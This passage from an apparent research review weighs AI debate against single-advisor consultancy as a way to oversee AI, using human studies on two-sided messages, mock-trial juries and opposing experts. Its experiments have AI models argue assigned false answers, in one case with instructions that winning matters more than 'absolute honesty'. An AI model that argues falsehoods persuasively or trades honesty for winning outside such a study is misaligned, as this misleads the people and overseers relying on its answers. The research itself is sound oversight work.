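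Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. When it defended a false statement, it had to stay consistent with a false account of the whole subject, in this case that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The judges had no verified quotations and were instructed not to look anything up. Each person judged only one session, so the results don't have the COVID-19 study's problem of using the same judges repeatedly.

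The 507 human judgments come from five experiments, some of them about group discussion. The basic comparison is between 92 people who judged a debate and 80 who judged a consultancy. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, which is no real change.

These two results compare each procedure with its own starting point, and the starting points were ten points apart. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve, and some of its rise may just be a return toward 50%. The debate group finished with 53 right out of 92 and the consultancy group with 39 right out of 80, an advantage for debate of 8.9 points (p about .25, 95% confidence interval roughly −6 to +24). Comparing the two groups' changes instead gives a gap of 19 points (p about .03), but that gap includes any part of debate's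 rise that was only a return toward 50%.

In two of the other experiments, people read a debate and answered on their own before any discussion began. Adding them brings the number who judged a debate to 324. As a group, they went from 48% right to 59% right, starting close to the consultancy group and finishing about ten points ahead of it (p of about .11). This is probably the study's best estimate of debate's advantage over consultancy, and it is still compatible with no advantage.

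People changed their minds in much the same pattern as in the COVID-19 study. Among those who began with the wrong answer, 58 of 167 (35%) corrected it after a debate and 16 of 39 (41%) after a consultancy. Among those who began with the right answer, 25 of 157 (16%) abandoned it after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 (44%) after a consultancy, a difference much too large to attribute to chance. Two teams using different topics, models and participants have therefore found that debate mainly helps people keep correct answers and is no better than a single advisor at correcting wrong ones.

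Carro and colleagues also sorted judges by whether their general picture of the subject was true or false. In the basic debate experiment, judges with the false picture gained 24 points and those with the true one gained 9. The difference fits the old idea about opposed audiences, but the judges with the false picture had started at only 20%, so they had more room to improve. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 10 points for judges with the false picture and 12 for the others, and both figures come from groups of fewer than fifty people.

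Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale after consultancy, and from 58 to 68 after debate.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Carro and colleagues compared debate and consultancy for one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, and both lowered its accuracy, from 85% to 79% after debate and from 84% to 77% after consultancy. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72% to 48%. Most of these models already got most of the answers right, so a debater defending a false statement had more correct answers to overturn than its opponent had wrong ones to fix. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less well when it has to change an existing belief.

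### Labels for training

Companies often replace RLHF's human raters with another AI model that labels answers as good or bad. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate makes these labels more accurate.

In their version of debate, a proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution. A critic reads the solution, decides whether it is correct, and argues for or against it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, which uses the same proposer but no critic. Each model argues only for the answer it chose, which removes the main complaint about consultancy as a baseline. The judge also has access to the same information as the other models. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 abstract puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that transforms one colored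 grid into another.

Elasky and colleagues scored the labels by *macro-F1* instead of accuracy. For each label, F1 is

2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect". Suppose that 70% of solutions are correct and a judge approves all of them. Its accuracy is 70%, but it never catches an incorrect solution, so its F1 scores are 0.82 and 0 and its macro-F1 is only 0.41. The gains below are therefore not on the same scale as the accuracy figures from the other experiments.

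| Model that argued | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. The third shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, so these numbers can depend a lot on wording.

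Elasky and colleagues found that in the successes, the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could from the solution alone, and the judge checked what the critic had written. In the failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection and treat it as evidence instead of checking it. Adding a critic made the gpt-oss judge do less checking of its own. When it reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of consultancies but in only 16% to 31% of debates.

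The data cannot show which of the two conditions matters more, because there were only five pairs of models and both conditions were present or absent together in every pair. It is still reasonable advice to find out, before relying on debate, whether the critic has information the judge lacks and whether the judge will check it.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Later rounds of argument added almost nothing to the gain from the critic's opening statement.

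This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues, who found little benefit from debate once the advisor could choose its answer and the judge could see everything. One likely reason is that the critic was free to agree, while the opponent in Kenton and colleagues' open debate had to attack the first debater's answer even when it was right. If a critic objects only when it sees a problem, the objection itself is useful evidence for the judge. The difference in results may also be partly due to the models, which were two years newer than those Kenton and colleagues used.

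### How far the advantage varies

The table below covers the experiments that compared debate with ordinary consultancy and reported accuracy for particular judges.

| Experiment | Judges | Hidden from the judge | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Story | 84% | 74% | +10 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | Story | 78% | 80% | −2 |
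| Khan and colleagues | People | Story | 88% | 78% | +10 |
| Khan and colleagues | AI model | Story | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Cited sources | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Cited sources | 71% | 52% | +19 |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Nothing | 58% | 49% | +9 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Nothing | 79% | 77% | +2 |

With human judges, debate's advantage over consultancy is surprisingly steady once the debaters are competent. Some of that steadiness must be luck, because most of these estimates could easily be off by several points, and the one from Carro and colleagues by far more. The advantage varies much more with AI judges, and the two largest figures come from judges that did little better than chance in consultancy.

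Access to evidence affects judges' accuracy more than it affects debate's advantage over consultancy. People who could see verified quotations from a hidden story were right 78% to 88% of the time after debate, while those who had only the debaters' claims about unfamiliar science were right 58% of the time. But accuracy after consultancy fell by about as much, so debate's advantage stayed about the same. Hidden evidence matters more when debate is compared with having no advisor. Kenton and colleagues' AI judges did clearly better with debate than alone only when there was a text they could not see.

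The rule that the consultant is wrong half the time may matter more than any of this. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those sessions. For overall accuracy to reach 74%, they must have been right in about 88% of the others. If the consultant argued for the right answer in a share *a* of sessions, and judges were no more or less trusting than before, their accuracy would be

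0.88*a* + 0.60(1 − *a*).

This equals debate's 84% when *a* is about 0.86. If the consultant were more reliable than that, judges would do better without debate. When Kenton and colleagues' AI consultant chose its own side on questions about a hidden article, it was right 88% of the time, and judges did do better without debate.

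## One balanced speaker and two opponents

Readers of a two-sided leaflet and judges of a debate both encounter objections, but in the leaflet, the writer raises them against their own conclusion. This affects which objections appear and how they are handled.

### One claim in a leaflet and in a debate

In the earlier example about cloth and surgical masks (whose quoted lines are fictional), the writer of the refutational leaflet brings up layered cloth masks and answers that even they fall short of surgical ones. The writer chose and worded this objection, had an answer ready before raising it, and was free to leave out any harder one. Under the discounting hypothesis, the writer also gets some credit for fairness, because readers notice that the leaflet mentions the other side.

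In a debate, the opponent picks the objection and has no reason to bring up layered masks if another objection would do more damage. The opponent might say, "Those tests clamped the fabric in a machine. On a face, a surgical mask gapes at the cheeks and air goes around it." Suppose the first debater answers that cloth masks gape too. A leaflet could end there, but in a debate the opponent can reply, "You can tie a cloth mask tight. My opponent still hasn't cited a test of either mask on a person." The first debater then has to produce such a test or let the judge notice that it is missing. Supporters of debate expect this extra turn to help the debater who is right, because a favorable test is more likely to exist if the claim is true.

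Neither debater gets credit for balance, because the judge knows each has to defend one answer. A debater who admits that the other side has a point may only give the opponent something to quote.

The older advice is to leave out objections that are new to the audience, but those are the objections a judge most needs an opponent to raise. A leaflet writer who followed the advice would mention the gap at the cheeks only if readers had already noticed their glasses fogging up.

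### What else changes along with the number of speakers

In a sidedness experiment, the speaker and the conclusion stay the same and the content varies. The Army's two talks differed only in the four minutes added to the two-sided one. Debate differs from consultancy in several ways at once. It has a second speaker and usually more text, the speakers are trying to beat each other, and each can reply to the other. If judges do better after debate, researchers still have to work out which of these differences is responsible.

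A debate can give the judge much more text than a consultancy. A judge might read 600 words in one of Carro and colleagues' debates, while their consultancies had the same number of rounds but only one consultant. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which used a similar format, turns were about 200 words long, or 1,200 words for a whole debate.

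Judges tend to favor the answer with more text supporting it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that people were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in the argument for it. But arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so this preference did not help people choose correctly.

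The amount of text probably isn't the main reason human judges do better after debate than after consultancy. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues allowed about as much text in both, and judges still scored ten points higher after debate. Elasky and colleagues tested this with AI judges by adding a second consultant that worked independently of the first. The judge's macro-F1 score rose by 2.1 points with one pair of models, which could easily be chance, and fell by 5.6 with another. Each consultant argued for the answer it had come up with, so the second gave the judge more advocacy but not necessarily an opposing case.

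The speakers' aims matter too. Rahman and colleagues told their consultant to state, before each argument, how important it was not to concede to the other side. They also told it that winning mattered more than "absolute honesty". Writing a nonrefutational message means conceding a point on purpose, so a consultant that followed these instructions would never have written one.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives a better idea of how much aims can matter, because it compares two AI speakers debating with two trying to resolve their disagreement together. In one set of tests, the speakers were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 56.5% after debate and 66.0% after joint resolution. With the small model Gemma 3 4B as the judge, the figures were 43.5% and 68.0%. Joint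 resolution did worse than debate in only one of the six comparisons for these speakers. The results cover only AI judges, but they suggest that a second speaker can be useful without trying to win.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the judges differed between consultancy and debate, as well as the speakers. All 68 participants judged consultancies first. The team then chose 51 of them to judge the debates, favoring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practiced and probably more careful. They don't seem to have known much more about the claims, since their answers before the debates were only slightly more accurate than those given before the consultancies. But careful people may be harder to talk out of a correct answer, so the choice of judges may account for some of debate's ten-point advantage.

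### Four steps from a lone advisor to a debate

Two setups between consultancy and debate make it easier to see what an opponent contributes. In the first, a single advisor also raises and answers objections, as in a refutational leaflet. In the second, called double consultancy, two advisors argue opposite sides but don't reply to each other.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tests three of these steps on the same 433 questions about stories that the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on the decisions of human judges. Each advisor spoke twice.

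| Step | Who raises objections to an advisor's answer | Who can answer them | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided advisor | Nobody, or the judge | The advisor, if the judge asks | 68% |
| One advisor who refutes objections | The same advisor | The same advisor | No experiment found |
| Two advisors who never meet | The other advisor, without having read the case | Nobody | 75% |
| Two advisors who rebut each other | The other advisor, after reading the case | The advisor under attack | 77% |

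A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that tested the equivalent of a two-sided message, in which a consultant must argue for an assigned answer and also raise and answer the objections to it. Earlier work, or research on how people use advice from computers, may include one. The experiment would be easy to run, because it needs only a change to the consultant's instructions. Without it, the results on one-sided and two-sided messages have no direct counterpart in research on AI advisors.

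Ordinary consultants already do something similar. The consultant in the 433-question experiment was told to defend one answer and criticize the other. But a refutational message has to mention at least one weakness in its own case, while a consultant can criticize the rival answer at length without mentioning any.

### One model arguing for both answers

The first study in *Confirmation bias* has the closest available substitute for a balanced advisor. Its 192 participants each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question unaided, then questioned an OpenAI chatbot and answered again. The researchers told them that the model was usually right, and chose the questions so that its own answer was right for three out of four. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read an argument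 for each answer, knowing that both came from the model.

Participants who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't, but the difference was not significant. The chatbot's own answers were right 75% of the time.

The arguments had a clearer effect on how much people trusted the chatbot. On average, participants' odds on the chatbot's answer rose about fivefold without the arguments and about threefold with them. For someone starting at 50%, that means rising to 83% without the arguments and 74% with them. The extra doubt was useful on questions the chatbot got wrong, where participants who had read both arguments were more accurate. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

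One model's two opposing arguments don't amount to a refutational message, because the pair had no overall conclusion and neither argument answered the other. If anything, the result is the opposite of what the sidedness literature would predict. Refuting objections is supposed to make people more willing to accept a speaker's conclusion, but seeing this model argue both ways made people less willing to accept its answer.

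### Two advisors who never meet

Parrish and colleagues tested whether two independent advisors are better than none. They hired 14 experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for a right or wrong answer to a question about each. An argument could have up to 500 characters and three quotations. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of ten cents if it was right and fifty cents if it was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

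The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look at each story. On the largest group of questions, they were right 68% of the time when they saw only the story, 73% when they also saw the quotations, and 72% when they saw both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations seem to have helped, perhaps by showing hurried readers where to look, but the arguments added nothing. In a later survey, 21 of 91 judges said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them, either from the start or after a while.

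Parrish and colleagues had no consultancy condition, so their experiment can't show whether two advisors are better than one. The 433-question experiment allows that comparison because it tested both consultancy and double consultancy. It also tested an intermediate condition, *ensembled consultancy*, in which the judge evaluates two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and the researchers average the results. Accuracy rose from 68% in consultancy to 72% in ensembled consultancy, although the judge never saw the two cases together. Averaging cancels out any general tendency to believe or disbelieve consultants, and lets a very strong case for one answer outweigh a vague case for the other.

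Showing the judge both cases, as in double consultancy, raised accuracy to 75%. The judge can then compare the two cases, instead of having to imagine the missing one as in a lone consultancy. The instructions in this experiment even told the judge to ask whether the consultant would have had stronger arguments if it had been defending the correct side.

Debate added another two points, so about seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate came from having a case for each answer. Rebuttal could account for only the other two, and it may not account for even those, because the debaters and consultants were trained differently.

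### Adding rebuttal

Parrish and colleagues suspected that their arguments had failed because neither side answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by paying professional writers to reply to the existing arguments, again with bonuses for persuading judges. Sixteen judges, selected for their accuracy in a trial run, answered after reading the arguments and again after reading the replies. They had up to five minutes each time and could abstain.

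The judges were right 72.8% of the time before the replies and 72.2% after them. With quotations but no arguments or replies, they were right 74.8% of the time at both points. None of these differences was significant. Increasing the penalty for wrong answers led judges to abstain more often, but the arguments still didn't help them. The exchange was also short compared with later debates, since the original writers couldn't respond to the replies.

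One of the paper's examples suggests why replies might add so little. The question was about the main concern of an alien ship, and the wrong answer involved bounty hunters. The advisor arguing for the right answer had already pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and repeated the point in reply to the other argument. When a question has only two possible answers, each advisor knows what the other has to argue and can attack it in advance. Two advisors who never see each other's arguments can therefore provide much of the rebuttal that a debate would.

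Experiments with AI judges had similar results. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, in which the debaters could not reply to each other, as after two-turn debates. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped for three pairs of models, and for those pairs the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases.

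The rebuttals may have been poor. In one transcript from the 433-question experiment, the debaters disagree about why a family in a story is traveling, and each dismisses the other's argument as "based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words. A judge who can't read the story learns little from two identical accusations. The debaters were copies of a small model from 2024, and stronger models might write more effective rebuttals.

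Rebuttal may also matter more on hard questions. The researchers counted a question as easy if the debater model, early in its training, picked the right answer to defend. On easy questions, judges were right 82.2% of the time after double consultancy and 82.5% after debate. On hard ones, the figures were 62.0% and 65.7%. The difference in training could explain this result too, but these experiments are not enough to conclude that replies are useless.

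### Questions from the judge

The classic sidedness studies used fixed messages. A soldier who wondered why the commentator had not mentioned Russian help could only write down the omission afterwards. In most consultancies with human judges, the judge could have asked the advisor about it. An ordinary consultancy can be more two-sided than a one-sided message, because the judge can raise objections that the advisor leaves out.

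This helps more if the judge knows what to ask. A judge who has never thought about how masks fit will not ask a consultant about gaps at the cheeks.

*Confirmation bias* shows that questioning a chatbot can help people find the right answer even when the chatbot is wrong. Each participant faced one question that the chatbot itself answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 got it right. In 40 of those 72 conversations, the researchers found that the participant had got contradictory information from the chatbot, worked out the right answer by approaching the question in different ways, or done both. In another 20, the chatbot had happened to argue for the right answer. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competently deceptive model, or one whose mistaken beliefs were consistent.

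A consultant who is trying to win can also avoid giving useful answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the judges' mistakes in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies to consultants obscuring the relevant evidence.

Khan and colleagues found that letting the judge ask questions had no effect on accuracy, and Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect in preliminary runs with an AI judge. In the 433-question experiment, the judge couldn't ask questions, and debate still led consultancy by nine points. So debate's advantage doesn't seem to depend on whether the judge can ask questions, at least for AI judges.

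Interaction may help human judges. Michael and colleagues give it as one reason their debates helped such judges when those of Parrish and colleagues had not. But they also let debates run longer and hid the story from judges completely, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

### Do both formats just supply missing counterarguments?

Someone defending the inference from sidedness research might say that it hardly matters who presents the counterarguments. People who have heard only one side lack them, and perhaps a balanced speaker can supply them as well as an opponent can.

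The double-consultancy results partly support this reply. In the 433-question experiment, most of debate's advantage came from hearing a case for each answer, which a two-sided message could in principle provide. If the advantage had come mostly from rebuttal, sidedness research would be mostly irrelevant, because the speakers it studies don't reply to an actual opponent.

But in double consultancy, the case for the other answer came from an advisor who was trying to win, and a two-sided message has no such advocate. A consultant assigned the wrong answer and told to mention an objection could choose the easiest one to answer. The judge might then hear something from both sides and still miss the decisive point. So although double consultancy shows that judges can do without most of the replies, it doesn't show that they can do without the second advocate.

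In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges whose first answer was right kept it in 49% of sessions with a consultant who argued against it and 90% of sessions with a consultant who argued for it. Debate judges, who heard both cases, kept a correct first answer 85% of the time. Hearing a full case for the truth seems to have protected them from most of the effect of the case against it, although part of the difference may be because more careful judges were selected for the debates. A leaflet that argued for the wrong answer and included one weak argument for the right one probably would not protect readers as well.

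An opponent adds less when judges can find the opposing case themselves. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the story, and the participants in *Confirmation bias* could question the chatbot. Neither group became significantly more accurate overall after reading arguments for both answers.

If the only difference were who is speaking, sidedness research would probably underestimate how well debate works when the judge has no other way to learn the case against an advisor. Balanced speakers can leave out the objections that would hurt them most, so experiments with them cannot measure what judges gain from hearing those objections.

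## Human studies in which two speakers oppose each other

If a lawyer leaves out an awkward fact in court, the opposing lawyer can bring it up. Psychologists have staged mock trials to study how this affects jurors, and political scientists have done similar work on rival campaign messages. These experiments resemble AI debate more than the leaflets and radio talks do, because the speakers want opposite outcomes. However, most of the researchers recorded which side people chose but could not say which side was right, and they usually wrote both sides' lines themselves.

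### Whether lawyers should volunteer bad facts

Lawyers disagree about whether to reveal facts and precedents that hurt their own case when the rules let them keep quiet. Supporters of *sponsorship theory* say they shouldn't, because jurors expect a lawyer to present the best possible case and will assume that any weakness the lawyer mentions is serious. Others think that volunteering a weakness makes the lawyer more credible and lets the lawyer explain it first. In a 1972 survey, 93% of lawyers in Washington, D.C. said they would not disclose unfavorable legal authority that the other side had failed to cite.

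In *Playing with Fire* (2008), Stanchi used persuasion research, including the sidedness experiments, to try to settle whether lawyers should volunteer weaknesses in their cases. Stanchi advised lawyers to volunteer weaknesses and rebut them, because two-sided messages that refute the opposing arguments do best in that research.

Stanchi then added five caveats that take back much of this advice. Lawyers should volunteer a weakness only if the other side is certain to raise it and they have a direct answer. The gain in credibility may depend on whether jurors see lawyers as informed experts or as salespeople. The protection fades with time and works less well on people who are thinking carefully. Sometimes it is better to answer an attack after it has been made. In a study of the 1988 US presidential campaign, answering an attack in advance worked better among strong party supporters. Among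 weak supporters, answering it afterwards worked better if the attack was about an issue, but not if it was about the candidate's character.

Several of these caveats apply only because there is an opponent. Most sidedness experiments have only one speaker, whereas a lawyer has to consider that the other side may bring up the weakness.

### Stealing thunder

Lawyers or witnesses *steal thunder* when they reveal a fact that damages their own side before the other side can. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, tested the tactic in two mock trials with students as jurors. In each trial, jurors heard the damaging fact from the side it hurt, from the opponent, or not at all.

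In the first trial, 257 students considered a charge of assault against a defendant with earlier convictions for the same crime. They were most likely to believe the defendant was guilty when the prosecutor revealed the convictions, less likely when the defense did, and least likely when nobody did. Stanchi points out that when the defense revealed the convictions, the judge's instructions also repeated that they were irrelevant, so the defense lawyer's disclosure may not account for all of the difference.

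The second trial, with 148 students, was about a shipyard worker who had died of lung cancer after exposure to asbestos. The worker's side relied on an expert who had used medical records to identify the cause. In an earlier trial, the same expert had testified that this method was not scientifically valid. In both versions that revealed the earlier testimony, the expert gave the same rather weak answer, that an expert could testify for either side of such a controversial issue.

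| Who revealed the earlier testimony | Jurors who found for the worker's side |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 58% |
| The opposing lawyer | 43% |
| The expert | 65% |

A sidedness experiment would compare the first and last rows, which differ by seven points. That difference corresponds to an r of about .07, close to the average of .08 for refutational messages, but with about fifty students in each group it could easily be chance. If the fact is going to come out anyway, the difference is 22 points, and this is the comparison that matters to someone facing an opponent. In the assault trial, volunteering the fact did worse than never mentioning it.

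It is harder to say whether stealing thunder helped jurors decide correctly. Williams and colleagues concluded that it changed verdicts by making the speaker more credible. An expert's candor may suggest honesty, but it is very weak evidence about asbestos. The three groups did not differ significantly on whether asbestos had caused the cancer. Jurors in the last two groups knew the same facts, so the 22-point difference between them suggests that at least one group gave the earlier testimony the wrong weight.

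### When the opponent exposes the tactic

Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, asked whether volunteering a damaging fact works only when the speaker also explains it away. Their mock jurors read about a driver charged with vehicular homicide after a head-on collision that killed the other driver. The defendant had been drinking at a party beforehand. In one version, the prosecutor drew this out. In another, the defendant volunteered it without comment, and in a third, he added that he had felt able to drive.

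Volunteering the fact without comment significantly reduced guilty verdicts, but adding the excuse made the reduction smaller and no longer significant. This is surprising given the results for nonrefutational messages, though it may be similar to the exception for advertisements. The researchers acknowledged that the excuse may also have been a bad one.

A second experiment varied what the prosecutor did next. Revealing the drinking first helped the defendant about equally whether or not the prosecutor went on to use it as evidence. But the benefit disappeared when the prosecutor accused the defendant of trying to manipulate the jury by revealing it first.

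Dolnik and colleagues also found that jurors saw the drinking as weaker and less damaging evidence when the defendant had volunteered it. The researchers could not tell whether jurors had reinterpreted the evidence before choosing a verdict or afterwards to justify it. Stanchi describes a later experiment in which stealing thunder reduced guilty verdicts only when a distracting task and a hard-to-follow recording made it difficult for jurors to concentrate.

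All of this is a reason not to apply the sidedness results to debate. A speaker who presents both sides may gain an advantage by seeming candid, but a debater's opponent can remove that advantage by calling the candor a trick. Forecasts based on speakers without opponents would still include it. The accusation doesn't necessarily make judges more accurate, since an opponent can make it whether the candor is sincere or calculated.

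These trials at least partly remove the mismatch between one speaker and two, because the sides have opposing interests and one can respond to the other. The other two mismatches remain, because the cases had no correct verdict and the researchers wrote the testimony.

### A second expert witness

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court. The justices thought cross-examination and contrary evidence would protect jurors from any that got through. Supporters of AI debate similarly hope that someone who can't assess an expert's claim unaided can do so once an opponent has attacked it.

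A second expert could help jurors tell sound testimony from unsound, or could make them doubt all experts. Suppose 100 jurors hear an expert with a sound study, another 100 hear one with a flawed study, and 70 in each group believe the expert. Then 100 of the 200 jurors are right: 70 who believed the sound study and 30 who rejected the flawed one. If a second expert lowers the number of believers to 50 in both groups, 100 jurors are still right. If the number instead falls to 40 only in the group that heard the flawed study, 130 are right. General doubt increases the number of jurors who are right only when unsound testimony is more common than sound.

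Margaret Kovera, a psychologist, reviewed three decades of research on this problem in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In experiments, Kovera and Lora Levett found that opposing experts mostly produced general doubt. In one, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defense expert's research was either sound or flawed, and some also read testimony from a prosecution expert. Adding the prosecution expert led to more guilty verdicts whether the defense expert's research was sound or flawed, and it made no difference whether the prosecution expert had discussed the research methods. Jurors seem to have concluded from the disagreement that scientists did not generally accept the research, and doubted both witnesses.

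*Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) reports three studies, using materials that included a sexual harassment trial, research on how suggestible children are, and a murder trial. Again, a traditional opposing expert made jurors skeptical of all the expert testimony instead of more sensitive to its quality. Levett also tested improvements to the procedure, but concluded that they needed more research.

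In another of Kovera's studies, 95% of lawyers said they would ask the judge to exclude an expert's study, whether it was good or bad. They also questioned the design of the good study as often as that of the flawed ones. Their objections would not have helped jurors much, because the lawyers would have made them regardless of the study's quality. The same problem arises in AI debates that assign one side to attack whatever the other has said.

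There were exceptions. Cross-examination helped jurors notice that a study had no control group, but not that a psychological test was unreliable. An opposing expert helped jurors judge a study's quality after using a visual demonstration to show them its flaws and explain how they undermined its conclusion. Jurors needed less scientific training to see why these objections mattered, because a missing control group is easy to describe and the expert laid out much of the reasoning in the demonstration.

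### Two experts who cancel out

In *Battling to a draw*, Mitchell and Garrett (2021) gave 1,716 jury-eligible adults a mock robbery trial and varied the testimony about fingerprints, a kind of evidence the public tends to think is infallible. The figure comes from *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary by CSAFE, the research center that funded the study.

| Fingerprint testimony | Voted to convict |
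|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% |
| Also a defense expert on how fingerprint comparison can go wrong | 58% |
| Also a defense expert who found the print too poor to compare | 38% |
| Also a defense expert who ruled the defendant out | 32% |

The prosecution's expert raised the conviction rate by 52 percentage points, and a defense expert who ruled out the defendant lowered it by 44. A general warning about errors lowered the rate much less than a competing conclusion about the print in the case. If AI debate works the same way, an opponent who says advisors can be wrong will be less effective than one who offers a different answer.

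The effect also depended on which mistake jurors considered worse. After hearing that the print was too poor to compare, jurors who thought false convictions were worse put the likelihood of guilt at 55 out of 100 on average, while those more worried about false acquittals put it at 69.

The drop from 76% to 32% is far larger than any effect in the sidedness reviews, but it doesn't show that the second expert made jurors more accurate. If the print really was the defendant's, the defense expert misled a large share of them. Like the stealing-thunder trials, Mitchell and Garrett's study had two opposing speakers but no known correct answer. It did not compare trials in which the match was right with trials in which it was wrong, so its results can't show whether jurors judged the evidence better or just became more doubtful in general.

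### Mock jurors with a better and a worse expert

In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) tested people on a question that had something close to a correct answer. They played 192 students a recording of a trial about whether chemicals called PCBs had caused a worker's colon cancer. Each side's expert described a study of rats. One study had a control group, realistic doses and peer review, and the other had none of these. Half the students heard the better study from the worker's expert, and half heard it from the company's. A verdict counted as accurate if it agreed with the better study.

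Lawyers cross-examined both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for each side. For half the students, a lawyer also exposed the flaws in the weaker study. The students then discussed the case in juries of six, and rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after doing so.

| Cross-examination of the weaker expert | Better expert, before | Weaker expert, before | Better expert, after | Weaker expert, after |
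|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and fees only | 4.64 | 4.88 | 4.76 | 4.36 |
| Flaws in the study as well | 4.52 | 4.45 | 5.07 | 3.52 |

Before the discussion, students gave the two experts similar credibility ratings even if they had heard about the flaws. Afterward, those who had heard about the flaws trusted the better expert more and the weaker one much less. Most of Levett and Kovera's results did not show this improvement in judgment. The effect on verdicts was smaller. On a 22-point scale that combined each student's verdict and confidence, exposing the flaws moved the average about one point toward the accurate end, although the researchers' statistical model estimated the effect at about four points.

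Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the accurate verdict within half an hour. Juries were more likely to reach it when members who already favored the better expert talked about matters such as credentials, which had nothing to do with which study was better. Irrelevant arguments can therefore help a jury reach the accurate verdict when members on the correct side make them, but members on the wrong side can make them too.

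This experiment removes two of the mismatches, since it has opposing experts and a standard of accuracy. The third remains, because the researchers wrote all the testimony and made sure the weaker study had flaws that a lawyer could easily explain. Every student also heard both experts, so Salerno and colleagues could not test whether two experts are better than one. Much of the improvement came during group discussion, whereas judges of AI debates usually decide alone.

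### Rival political messages

Dennis Chong and James Druckman ran experiments in 2007 on two political issues, the management of urban growth and the right of an extremist group to hold a rally. Participants read *frames*, which are arguments that make one consideration seem central. For the rally, that consideration could be free speech or public safety. Some participants read frames for one side and others read frames for both. The strength of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it. Strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel out, but when a strong frame opposed a weak one, the strong frame tended to have more influence on people's opinions.

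In experiments published in 2010, opposing messages neutralized each other when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. A debate presents both sides in one sitting, so this work suggests that debate judges are less likely than voters in a long campaign to side with whoever spoke last.

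Chong and Druckman identified strong frames by asking other people how effective they found them, so a "strong" frame isn't necessarily an accurate one. If the stronger argument wins, debate will help judges when the truth is easier to argue for convincingly, and hurt them when a falsehood is. Framing experiments can't show which is more common, because questions like whether to allow a rally depend partly on values and have no correct answer. These experiments have two sides instead of a single speaker, but the sides don't reply to each other, and the other two mismatches remain.

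### Experiments with a known answer

Economists and political scientists have tested opposing speakers in simpler settings where the researchers know the truth. In 2000, Michael Block and colleagues compared two ways of uncovering a hidden fact. In the inquisitorial version, a neutral official led the questioning, and in the adversarial version the opposing parties did. The inquisitorial version worked better when one party knew the fact and the other knew nothing, but the adversarial version worked better when the less informed party had a clue about it.

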